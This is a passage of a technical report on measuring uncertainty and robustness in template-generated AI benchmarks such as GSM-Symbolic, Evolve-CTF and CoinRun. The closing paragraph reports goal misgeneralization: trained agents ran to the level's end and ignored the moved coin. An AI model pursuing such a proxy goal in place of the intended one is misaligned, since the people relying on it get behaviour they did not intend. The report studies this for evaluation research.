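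*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* uses the second common method, a bootstrap over templates. A program draws T templates at random from the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the variants of each template it draws, computes the average score, and repeats this thousands of times. The range is the middle 95% of these averages. Chandrahas's (2026) free Python package, *evalci*, has a function that resamples whole groups this way. An ordinary bootstrap draws single items, so it would split up the variants of each template and repeat the original mistake.

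If a tester runs each variant several times, the repeated answers also belong in the template's group. Treating them as separate data would be the same error as treating variants of one template that way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. On a set of 328 prompts, the company counted four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. In one of those cases, only about half of the sampled responses were bad, so the count doesn't show how often a user would have received a bad response.

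Squaring the ratio of Miller's clustered standard errors to his unclustered ones gives the design effect. The table below applies this calculation to his results and adds the GSM-Symbolic estimates. It also includes a test from *DiagnosticIQ*, in which De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions about industrial equipment from 118 maintenance rules written by engineers.

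| Test | Groups | Items | Approximate ρ | Approximate effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 1,045 passages | 3,498 | 0.1 | 2,900 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 588 passages | 9,622 | 0.5 | 1,030 |
| MGSM, translated word problems | 250 problems | 2,500 | 0.3 | 700 |
| DiagnosticIQ, maintenance | 118 rules | 5,180 | 0.2 | 500 |
| GSM-Symbolic, GPT-4o | 100 templates | 5,000 | 0.3 | 340 |
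| GSM-Symbolic, Gemma2-9b-it | 100 templates | 5,000 | 0.5 | 213 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number is only about a third as large because it has fewer passages and because results on the same passage agree more closely. In every row, the effective number is between the number of groups and the number of items, so counting each group as a single task would understate the evidence. For GSM-Symbolic, the effective number is much closer to the number of templates than to the number of items.

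The DiagnosticIQ row differs from the paper it comes from. De Silva and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective number of about 130. But their error bars are only 3.2 times wider when they group questions by rule, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective number near 500. If ρ were 0.896, a model would have to solve less than 10% or more than 90% of the questions for at least 70% of the rules, but they report that only 18.8% of rules, on average, fall in those ranges. Perhaps 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's *average* over 44 questions, which is a different intraclass correlation. A ρ of about 0.16 between single questions would produce that figure. The design-effect formula uses the correlation between single questions, so it is worth checking which kind a paper reports before using its figure.

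Even with the milder correction, grouping matters when comparing models. De Silva and colleagues tested whether the top two models really differed. Treating the questions as unrelated gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear 15% of the time by chance if the models were equally good. The p-value rose to 0.51 when they grouped the questions by rule, and no two of the four closest models differed significantly under that grouping.

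### When there are only a few templates

Both the clustered standard error and the template bootstrap use the templates in the test to estimate how much templates differ from one another. This works reasonably well with 100 templates but can fail badly with five.

Suppose a model always solves 80% of the templates of some kind and never solves the other 20%. A tester who draws five templates has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of getting only templates the model solves. The model then scores 100%, which is 20 points too high. The clustered standard error is zero and every bootstrap sample also averages 100%, so neither method indicates any uncertainty. Testing more variants of the same five templates can't reveal the error. With 20 templates, the chance of drawing only templates the model solves falls to about 1%.

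Didenko and colleagues cite a review by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, which found that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. A common rule of thumb is to have about 50 groups. With 11 to 20, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the problem by simulating test results from models whose true accuracy they had set. The usual error bars rely on the CLT, or central limit theorem, which is the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For each of 100 accuracy values, Bowyer and colleagues generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's 95% range contained the true accuracy, which should happen 95% of the time.

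Even when questions were unrelated, ordinary 95% error bars contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. When questions came in groups, neither ordinary nor clustered error bars reached their stated coverage on small data sets. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues compared, only a hierarchical Bayesian model was accurate at all four data set sizes.

The Bayesian model describes how the results might have arisen and then looks for descriptions that fit:

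- **Overall accuracy.** The model has an accuracy θ over all templates of the relevant kind. Before seeing any results, the method treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
- **Templates.** Each template has its own probability of success, which varies around θ. A number d controls the spread: a small d produces templates that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and a large d makes the templates alike.
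- **Variants.** The model solves each variant with its template's probability.

In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), so the method uses many values of ρ rather than one. The program draws 10,000 random pairs of θ and d. It weights each pair by the probability that the pair would have produced the observed number of successes on every template, then resamples the pairs according to those weights. The range is the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. The slowest calculation in the study took about 200 milliseconds.

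The probability in the weighting step comes from the beta-binomial distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also recommends that distribution, and says that putting the effective number of tasks into a formula for unrelated items is only a first approximation.

In the example of five solvable templates, the Bayesian range would extend well below 100%, because the calculation allows for other templates behaving differently. But the width of that range comes from assumptions made before the test, and the one about d is strong. Bowyer and colleagues gave d an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which leaves less than a 2% chance that ρ is below 0.2 and almost rules out a value like RACE-H's 0.1. Their simulations drew d from the same distribution, so they tested the method under favourable conditions. Further checks varied the true accuracy but kept the assumption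 about d.

Results from 100 templates would largely outweigh a poor assumption about d, but five templates might not be enough. If the true ρ is low, the range will probably be wider than necessary, which is a safer mistake than a range that is too narrow. A tester with few templates can repeat the calculation with a different distribution for d and report how much the range changes.

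## What variants measure: how steadily a model applies one skill

Extra variants of a template soon stop improving an estimate of overall ability, but they show how often a model that can solve a problem keeps solving it when the details change. Testers can score this consistency in several ways, and two models can tie on one measure but differ widely on the others.

In the hypothetical results below, 1 means solved and 0 means failed. The original is the question from which someone built the template.

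| Template | Model | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Variant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toys | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooking | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone bill | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone bill | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both models solve 10 of the 15 variants. The other measures separate them:

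| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Share of the 15 variants solved | 67% | 67% |
| Drop | Score on the originals minus the average score | 0 points | 33 points |
| Spread within a template | p(1 − p), where p is the share of a template's variants solved, averaged over templates | 0 | 0.21 |
| Solved on every variant | Share of templates with no failure | 67% | 0% |
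| Worst-case score | Lowest score on any one column of variants | 67% | 33% |

The last two measures depend heavily on the number of variants. A model with a 98% chance on each variant has a 90% chance of solving five in a row but only a 36% chance of solving 50, so a report of either measure should state the number of variants. If a tester picks the worst variant of each template separately, the worst-case score equals the share of templates solved on every variant.

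Real models show the same gap between measures. When Długosz and colleagues reran GSM-Symbolic, Google's Gemma2-27b-it solved 87.6% of the variants. But its answers were all correct or all incorrect on only 56 of the 100 templates, so it solved every variant of at most 56 templates.

### Separating the variant from the rerun

Model B failed two of the five cooking variants. Those two may contain numbers that the model always gets wrong, or the model may have a 60% chance of solving any cooking problem and might fail different variants on another run. One attempt per variant isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

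Let q be the model's chance of solving a particular variant on a fresh attempt, and p the average of q over the template's variants. The variance of a single result then splits in two:

p(1 − p) = variance of q between variants + average of q(1 − q).

The first term comes from the choice of variant and the second from rerunning. A tester can estimate the second by running each variant twice. The two attempts disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the share of variants with disagreements estimates the rerun term. Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 variants and its two attempts disagree on 12 of them. The total variance is 0.24, the rerun term is 0.12, and the choice of variant accounts for the remaining 0.12.

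Mirzadeh and colleagues mostly avoided rerun noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word or word fragment, so a repeat should give the same answer. They couldn't do this for OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which didn't offer that setting. Nearly all the spread in the other 23 models' scores therefore came from the variants.

If a model is about equally likely to continue correctly or incorrectly, changing Sophie to Winnie may change its answer much as random sampling would in ordinary use. A changed answer therefore doesn't mean the names and numbers mattered in any interesting way.

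### The 2024 findings

GSM-Symbolic became the best-known test of this kind because of its conclusion that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. The evidence came from 25 models, most of them small.

Scores varied across the 50 sets of questions, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 22 averaged lower on the variants than on the 100 original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, and also made them vary more.

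Mirzadeh and colleagues also went beyond surface changes by adding clauses that make a problem take more work to solve. One question gives the price of a phone call as $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

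One version of the test adds supposedly irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 | Variants | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
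|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight worked variants of the same question before the one with the remark. This helped some of the weaker models but not the stronger ones. The researchers took three results together as a sign that the models were matching questions to familiar examples: scores moved when only names or values changed, scores fell faster as questions gained clauses, and the models tended to turn any number in the text into an operation.

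Even in this table, the small drop from the originals to the variants looks quite different from the collapse in the last column. The replies also treat them separately.

### Was the drop more than chance?

Ivanova and colleagues objected that some variation between sets is inevitable unless a model never makes arithmetic slips.

They then compared each model's score on the originals with its score on the variants, using Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. The two scores differed significantly for only 4 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

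Two of those four results are doubtful, because Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are among the models whose published scores duplicate those of their instruction-tuned versions. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7b themselves, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, a drop of 0.3 points instead of the published 24. Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. The scores of the other two models, Phi-2 and the Mistral model, dropped significantly in both analyses.

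Ivanova and colleagues also measured how often two of the models made mistakes in plain addition, and applied the results to the toy template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the numbers GSM-Symbolic allows, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to Sophie's. This 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. Llama3-8b-instruct, whose score hadn't dropped, had a gap of only 0.8 points. This is only one template, but larger numbers could plausibly account for much of the drop in some models.

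Mirzadeh and colleagues, however, checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 7.9.

The critics' explanation for the growing spread of scores on harder problems is also incomplete. They point out that the variance of each answer, p(1 − p), rises as the average score p falls towards 50%, so harder questions should produce more variable scores. If each of Phi-3-mini's answers were an independent coin flip weighted by its average score, the standard deviation over 100 questions would rise from 3.9 points to 4.8 as two clauses are added, but the published figures rise from 2.9 to 5.8. Either the sets of harder questions were smaller, or something besides a lower average increased the spread.

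#### The original authors' answer

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report their own test of whether a model's average score across the 50 sets differs significantly from its score on the originals. The difference is significant for nearly every model, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as the exceptions. But the test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from a single filling of each template.

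For these templates, it is fairer to treat the originals as a 51st set. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the 50 variant sets, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points. Its score on the originals is about 2.6 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance roughly 1% of the time. Fisher's test does not detect this because it does not account for the templates that the originals and variants share.

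Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. A pupil who has mastered primary-school mathematics but nothing more advanced will always score 50% on a test that is half primary-school and half high-school questions. Treating each of the pupil's answers as a coin flip would wrongly predict that the score varies from test to test. In their view, a true reasoner who solves the original question should also solve every renamed copy, which Gemma2-9b fails to do.

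The intraclass correlation is 1 for the pupil and 0 for the coin flipper. The earlier estimates for these models lie between the two, so the models match neither. The renamed copies support part of the paper's argument. Their numbers are the same as in the originals, so harder arithmetic can't explain why a model fails them. Such failures show that a model is less reliable than an ideal reasoner, but it may still be reasoning, since people who understand a method also make slips.

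#### A regression with a baseline for each template

With only published averages to work from, Ivanova and colleagues couldn't match each original to its own variants. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models, recorded every answer, and fitted this model to each one's results:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + bV + uₜ.

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ is a separate baseline for each template t, which allows for some templates being easier than others in both forms. The odds ratio, eᵇ, is the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving the original from the same template. For Phi-2 it was 0.23, so on a template where Phi-2 had even odds of solving the original, its chance of solving a variant would be 0.23/1.23, or about 19%.

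They refitted the statistical model 2,000 times on resampled templates to get error bars. The difference was significant for 8 of the 20 language models, and all 8 did worse on the variants. An earlier analysis, with a single fit per model, had found significant differences for two more. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average, and after they corrected for this, only Phi-2's difference was still significant.

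Długosz and colleagues then allowed for the size of the numbers in each question, which they measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The sum is 5.1 for Sophie's problem (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.3 for Winnie's (72, 47, 29 and 215). Each one-unit increase in the sum multiplied Phi-2's odds of answering correctly by 0.76, so the bigger numbers alone would make its odds about 45% lower on Winnie's problem than on Sophie's.

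| Test | Models that differ significantly |
|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues: average of the sets against a fixed original score | Nearly all |
| Ivanova and colleagues: originals and variants as unrelated questions | 4 of 25, one of them better on variants |
| Długosz and colleagues: a baseline for each template | 8 of 20 |
| The same, corrected for making 20 tests | 1 of 20 |
| The same eight, uncorrected, allowing for number size | 4 of 8 |

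The last row does not show that number size explains the drop in the other four models. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio did move considerably closer to 1 (no effect), from 0.33 to 0.59. Gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, but that was enough to raise its p-value from 0.030 to 0.081. Most of its estimated drop remained, with more uncertainty around it.

The lack of a significant drop in the other 12 models is also weak evidence. The test has only 100 original questions, each asked once, so it can easily miss a drop of 4 or 5 points. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but this isn't conclusive because all 20 answered the same originals. If those happen to be slightly easier than the typical question from their templates, every model will seem to drop. Ivanova and colleagues ran a pooled test on seven less closely related models and found some evidence of a general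 decline, significant at the 5% level but not at 1%.

The cause of the drop in scores probably differs from model to model. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight affected models to write a short Python function instead of doing the sums themselves. Phi-2 had fallen from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants. With Python, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Arithmetic errors are the obvious explanation for its earlier drop, although Phi-2 had also left many questions blank under the standard prompt. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the team found no explanation except patterns learnt in training, which could include memorised test questions.

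The set-up may affect scores more than any of this. The two teams' scores for one model on the same 5,000 variants differ by up to 27 points, perhaps because the teams used different model versions or slightly different prompts.

### The irrelevant remarks

Chance alone can't explain why the models did so much worse when supposedly irrelevant remarks were added to the problems. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop highly significant for every model and considered it the most interesting result in the paper. But the remarks may not have been irrelevant.

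The March 2026 rerun with audited remarks, described earlier, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores fell about as much as they had in 2024 on the full set of new remarks, but by only 0 to 2 points on the 117 that passed the audit, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improvements in the models can't explain this, since GPT-4o was one of the original models. More likely, the models were acting on information that a reasonable person might also have thought relevant.

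With 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 30. A more serious worry is that a language model audited the remarks and may have kept those that language models easily ignore. One remark it kept said that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which gives little reason to subtract. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set accepted by the model that wrote the remarks. This only partly eases the worry, because that model was also a language model and may have had the same bias.

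Some of the 2024 failures were also real mistakes. In one problem, some models subtracted the smaller kiwis from the total, though size doesn't affect the count. Another problem asks what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. The size of the drop in scores can't show how often models made such mistakes, because the same scores include questions with two defensible answers.

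### When more variants uncover failures

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, provide a case where extra sampling quickly revealed failures and another where it revealed nothing. They used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their test asks for five other uses of the rule:

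- writing a program that carries it out
- judging whether five pairs of grids obey it
- inventing a new pair
- repairing a corrupted pair
- working backwards from an output to a possible input

The team picked 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five once, leaving out those with trivially simple rules, and gave the model ten new configurations of each. It failed at least one configuration on 15 puzzles, and on 11 of those it failed within the first two. On average, it fully passed 70% of the configurations. If that rate had been the same for every puzzle, the chance of passing all ten configurations of a given puzzle would have been about 3% (0.7¹⁰), yet the model did so on five of the 20. So GPT-5.4 applied some rules more reliably than others, and a single pass did not show which.

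Beger and colleagues caution that this result mixes the effect of new grids with ordinary variation between runs. To give a rough idea of the proportions, another of their experiments repeated the test ten times with the same random seed, apparently on the same 20 puzzles. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the five uses in 25.5% of trials, compared with 30% with fresh configurations. If the same seed meant the same grids, most of the failures would have happened without new variants. The comparison is loose because the repeats seem to have included new attempts at the program, while the tests with fresh configurations kept the old one.

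The team first checked each program on 50 generated grids, along with other grids. Raising that number to 1,000 and then adding up to 10,000 more changed no program's result. A finished program makes no random errors, and 50 grids are enough to expose almost any error that affects more than about 6% of cases. Further grids are useful only if they come from a different source. When Beger and colleagues drew grids from a second generator that interprets the rules more broadly, the share of correct programs fell to roughly 3%.

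They also compared variety with repetition. Testing five uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing one use five times. They see this as an argument for variety, but most of the difference comes from the task of inventing a new pair. Without that task, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

### Searching for the hardest variants

Random sampling can miss rare failures, so Mondorf and colleagues searched for them in rounds, keeping the 16 variants with the most unusual responses each time. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 16 variants kept for the median template.

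| Model | Drop with random variants | Drop with searched variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Random sampling would have made the larger model look almost perfectly robust. But Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the same size, dropped by only 2.3% on its searched variants, so a large model is not necessarily fragile under search.

The searched score averages over every variant the search visited, up to 3,840 per template. It is not the failure rate an ordinary user would see, and it is not a true worst case, since a longer search would probably find more failures. It is most useful for comparing models under the same search limit, or when someone might choose the inputs deliberately.

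The failures seem to have something in common across templates. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest third of the variants it had got wrong, then tested it on templates it hadn't seen in that training. Its score rose from 69.3% to 83.0%, while training on the easiest third raised it only to 72.9%.

Filtering variants can have as large an effect as searching for them. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports scores on altered GSM8K questions under six filter settings. With no filter, Grok 3's score fell by 1.09%, which was not significant. At the strictest setting, it fell by 13.96%.

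### What each kind of result supports

A drop in score on the variants is evidence that the original score overestimates how well the model would do on other questions from the same generator, but it doesn't show why. Before attributing the drop to pattern matching, a tester has to rule out larger numbers, ambiguous wording and an easy set of original questions. The tester can do this with little effort by using variants that change only the names, drawing numbers from around the original values, giving the model a calculator, and filling each template several times within the original range instead of once.

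The spread in a model's results across variants supports a claim about its reliability, once the tester subtracts the variation that reruns alone would produce. A model that solves 60% of the cooking variants can carry out the procedure, but not reliably enough for someone who needs a correct answer every time. The spread doesn't show that the model lacks the method, or whether a wrong answer came from a misunderstanding or a slip in the last line.

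Consistently high scores across variants are good evidence that a model applies a procedure steadily, within the generator's range and with the prompt used. The evidence is stronger with more variants, since even 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. These scores don't measure how steadily the model applies other procedures.

A small drop in score is weak evidence of robustness when the original score is low. Gemma2b dropped less than 3 percentage points, from 11% on the originals to 8.2% on the variants, but it solved so few of the problems that it had hardly any robustness to measure.

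## When a changed parameter tests a different skill

Variants of a template measure robustness only if they require the same skill. If a new number or file layout requires a skill the original didn't, a failure may mean that the model lacks that skill, not that it applies the original one inconsistently. Designers of school and intelligence tests faced this problem decades ago because they wanted many equally difficult versions of an exam.

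### Radicals and incidentals

In 2002 the psychologist Sidney Irvine called the features that determine how demanding an item is *radicals*, and the surface features that shouldn't matter *incidentals*. In a statistics question, whether the solver has to apply Bayes' rule is a radical and the cover story is an incidental. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which people learn a list of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, and the particular numbers are incidentals as long as the generator leaves out easy ones such as 222.

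Test designers use some words differently from AI researchers. They call items that differ only in incidentals "isomorphs" or "clones", and *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, uses "variant" only for items that differ in a radical. In this report, a variant can be either kind of item.

Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, build the distinction into a statistical model. Leaving out guessing, it has two parts:

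chance of a correct answer = Φ(a(θ − b))

b = sum of the effects of the item's radicals + ε

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak solvers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. All clones in a family have the same radicals and therefore the same sum. The incidentals contribute only ε, a random shift that averages zero.

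Some invented numbers show the difference in scale. Let a = 1 and θ = 1, and suppose a plain statistics question has a difficulty of 0. The student solves it 84% of the time. Cover stories that shift the difficulty by 0.2 either way change the success rate to between 79% and 88%. If needing Bayes' rule adds 1.5 to the difficulty, the rate falls to 31%.

The practical appeal is that nobody has to try out each new clone. In *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, Glas and van der Linden (2003) had already proposed an exam that picks the family best suited to a person's estimated ability and then draws a clone from it at random.

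However, the formula contains only one ability, θ, so in this model Bayes' rule makes the question a harder test of that same ability. Describing a student who is excellent at all of statistics except Bayes' rule would take a second θ. Gierl, Zhou and Alves note in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that radicals may change a test's dimensionality, meaning the number of separate abilities it measures, as well as its difficulty. A radical may therefore test a new skill or only make the old one harder to apply, and a drop in scores alone doesn't show which.

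### How closely clones match

Whether a feature is incidental is an empirical question, and results with human test-takers are mixed. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* found very similar difficulties among clones of antonym and analogy questions in the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. It projected that scoring people using only information about each family of clones, rather than each question, would reduce precision by less than 10%.

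Clones of a matrix puzzle can differ considerably in difficulty. In these puzzles, the solver sees a 3×3 grid of shapes with one cell missing and picks the missing piece from four options. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* (Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,501 adults to 384 puzzles, made as six clones each of 64 templates. Clones of a template had the same number of shapes and rules, but one of the two ways of writing the wrong options lowered an average person's accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with the other. After the researchers allowed for everything they had measured, unexplained differences between clones still made up 35% of the variation in difficulty. For a puzzle of medium difficulty, the typical gap between two clones with the same kind of wrong options works out at roughly 13 percentage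 points in accuracy.

The wrong options probably matter because they affect which shortcuts are available. If they are all small alterations of the right answer, a solver could in theory work out the answer from the options without looking at the grid. If they differ more from the right answer, it may stand out. The choice of wrong options may therefore have changed how some people solved the puzzle, even though the designers could have treated it as cosmetic.

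*Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2016) found in simulations that ignoring differences between clones biased the estimates for items but hardly affected the estimates of people's abilities. Some variation among clones is therefore acceptable when only an overall score is needed, but it undermines any claim that the clones are interchangeable.

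Jahn and colleagues also point out that if every person gets the same clones, the analyst can distinguish a clone that is hard for everyone from one that was hard for a particular person. Giving each person fresh clones covers more of what the generator can produce, but the analyst can no longer make that distinction. The same tradeoff applies to AI testing, so a tester comparing language models could use the same seeds for all of them and add some fresh seeds for each.

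### Changes of representation, instance and requirements

A recent study of AI agents uses three categories where Irvine had two. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VISE*, studied written instruction files that tell an agent how to use its tools on a task, and changed the tasks to see whether the files still helped:

- **Representation.** The file paths, field names or file format change.
- **Instance.** The data records change, or the details of who is authorised to do what.
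- **Coupled requirements.** Constraints or outputs that depend on one another change, so that altering one part of the solution means altering others.

New file paths are almost purely incidental. Coupled requirements are the most likely to be radicals, because the old sequence of steps may no longer give a valid result. Refilling a template's slots is a change of instance, which falls between the two and is hard to classify. In the toy problem, for example, a new total is incidental unless it forces the solver to borrow.

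The results fit this ordering only in part, and the three categories are more useful here than the scores. For four of the methods for improving instruction files, changes to coupled requirements lowered scores most. Two other methods scored lower under all three kinds of change, and one scored higher under all three. An agent with no instruction file averaged 41.7 out of 100 on the original tasks and 41.1 on the changed ones, so the changed tasks weren't much harder overall. But its score differed by 8 points between two runs of the *same* tasks, which is more than most of the differences being compared. The experiment also measures whether written instructions carry over to a changed task, and an agent might have a skill that its instructions describe badly.

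### Twenty-four versions of a security exercise

Evolve-CTF is a cleaner experiment because each change leaves the program's behaviour and its weakness intact. Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models, released between June and December 2025, on 24 versions of each of 16 exercises. Four of the models also ran with a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, so each single-version row in the table below covers 1,040 attempts (16 exercises × 13 configurations × 5 attempts).

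| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| New names and one kind of addition (4 versions) | 81.2–96.1% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation, alone or with other changes (12 versions) | 22.9–28.8% |

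Names and comments were incidentals for these models in the full sense of the word. Loops were a little less so.

The four additions together lowered success more than their separate effects predict. If each had lowered success by the same proportion as it did alone, about 82% of attempts would have succeeded, but only 64% did. Program length doesn't explain the gap, because the tool limits each kind of addition in the combined version to keep the program about as long as it is with one kind. The models also worked differently on the versions with all four additions, relying heavily on text search to find the relevant lines. They made 8,776 tool calls on those versions, compared with 4,440 on the unchanged exercises and 4,535 on the renamed ones.

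That could be a new skill, finding the relevant code in a cluttered program, or the old skill under a heavier load. The reasons for failure favour the second explanation. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and only about 1% came from submitting wrong answers. Nobody has rerun the experiment with a much higher token limit, which would help to settle the question.

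When a program is obfuscated, a solver who needs to read it must first unpack it. Obfuscation also changes the names, but renaming alone lowers scores by less than one point, so nearly all of the 70-point drop comes from the rest of the process. In the logs that Honarvar and colleagues read, successful attempts typically recognised the compression and wrote a script to undo it. In one failed attempt, a model tried the same approach but made a syntax error in its script. It used most of its budget on other approaches and had too little left once the script worked.

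The average of 23% to 29% combines two kinds of exercise. Three of the 16 only require the solver to run the program, perhaps with some input, and the models solved those easily in every version. If the models solved those three every time, they account for almost 19 points of the average, and the success rate on the other 13 obfuscated exercises was only about 5% to 12%. Obfuscation was therefore an incidental for the three exercises that didn't require reading the code and a radical for the 13 that did.

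Solving one of the 13 variants still demonstrates the original skill, since the model had to unpack the program and then exploit the weakness. A failure is weak evidence about that skill, because the same models solved the plain versions almost every time. Failures mostly measure whether a model can unpack the program within its budget. Because that step is the same in all 12 obfuscated versions of every exercise, those 192 items add only one skill to the test.

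The choice of model mattered less than the change to the program. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best overall and Mistral's Magistral did worst, with the others close together. The high reasoning setting made little difference. Stronger models have come out since, and for some, unpacking may already be as routine as reading renamed code.

### Levels that look the same to the designer

The security exercises show that a change that is trivial for one task can be decisive for another. Video games showed earlier that the effect of a change also depends on the solver.

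In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of the level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A seed determines each level. To a designer, all the levels test the same skill. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 fixed levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on unseen levels. They did this with both a small neural network and a larger one.

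| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. It must have learned something general to solve the rest, but part of its success depended on the particular levels it had trained on. For an agent like this, a new level can require a skill that the old levels didn't. The larger network, trained on 16,000 levels, did about equally well on old and new levels. The same generator produced the levels in both cases, and only the agent differed. The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game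 from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones.

Procgen extended the approach to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment the agents always met the levels in the same order, as in many older game benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Researchers still test agents on unseen levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on 200 levels of each game and tests on an unlimited set of others.

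An agent can score perfectly on unseen levels without having learned the skill the designer meant to test. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a test in which CoinRun's coin was moved from the end of the level to a random spot. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Because the generator had always put the coin at the end, collecting it and running to the right produced the same result, so no number of ordinary levels could have shown which of the two the agents had learned.

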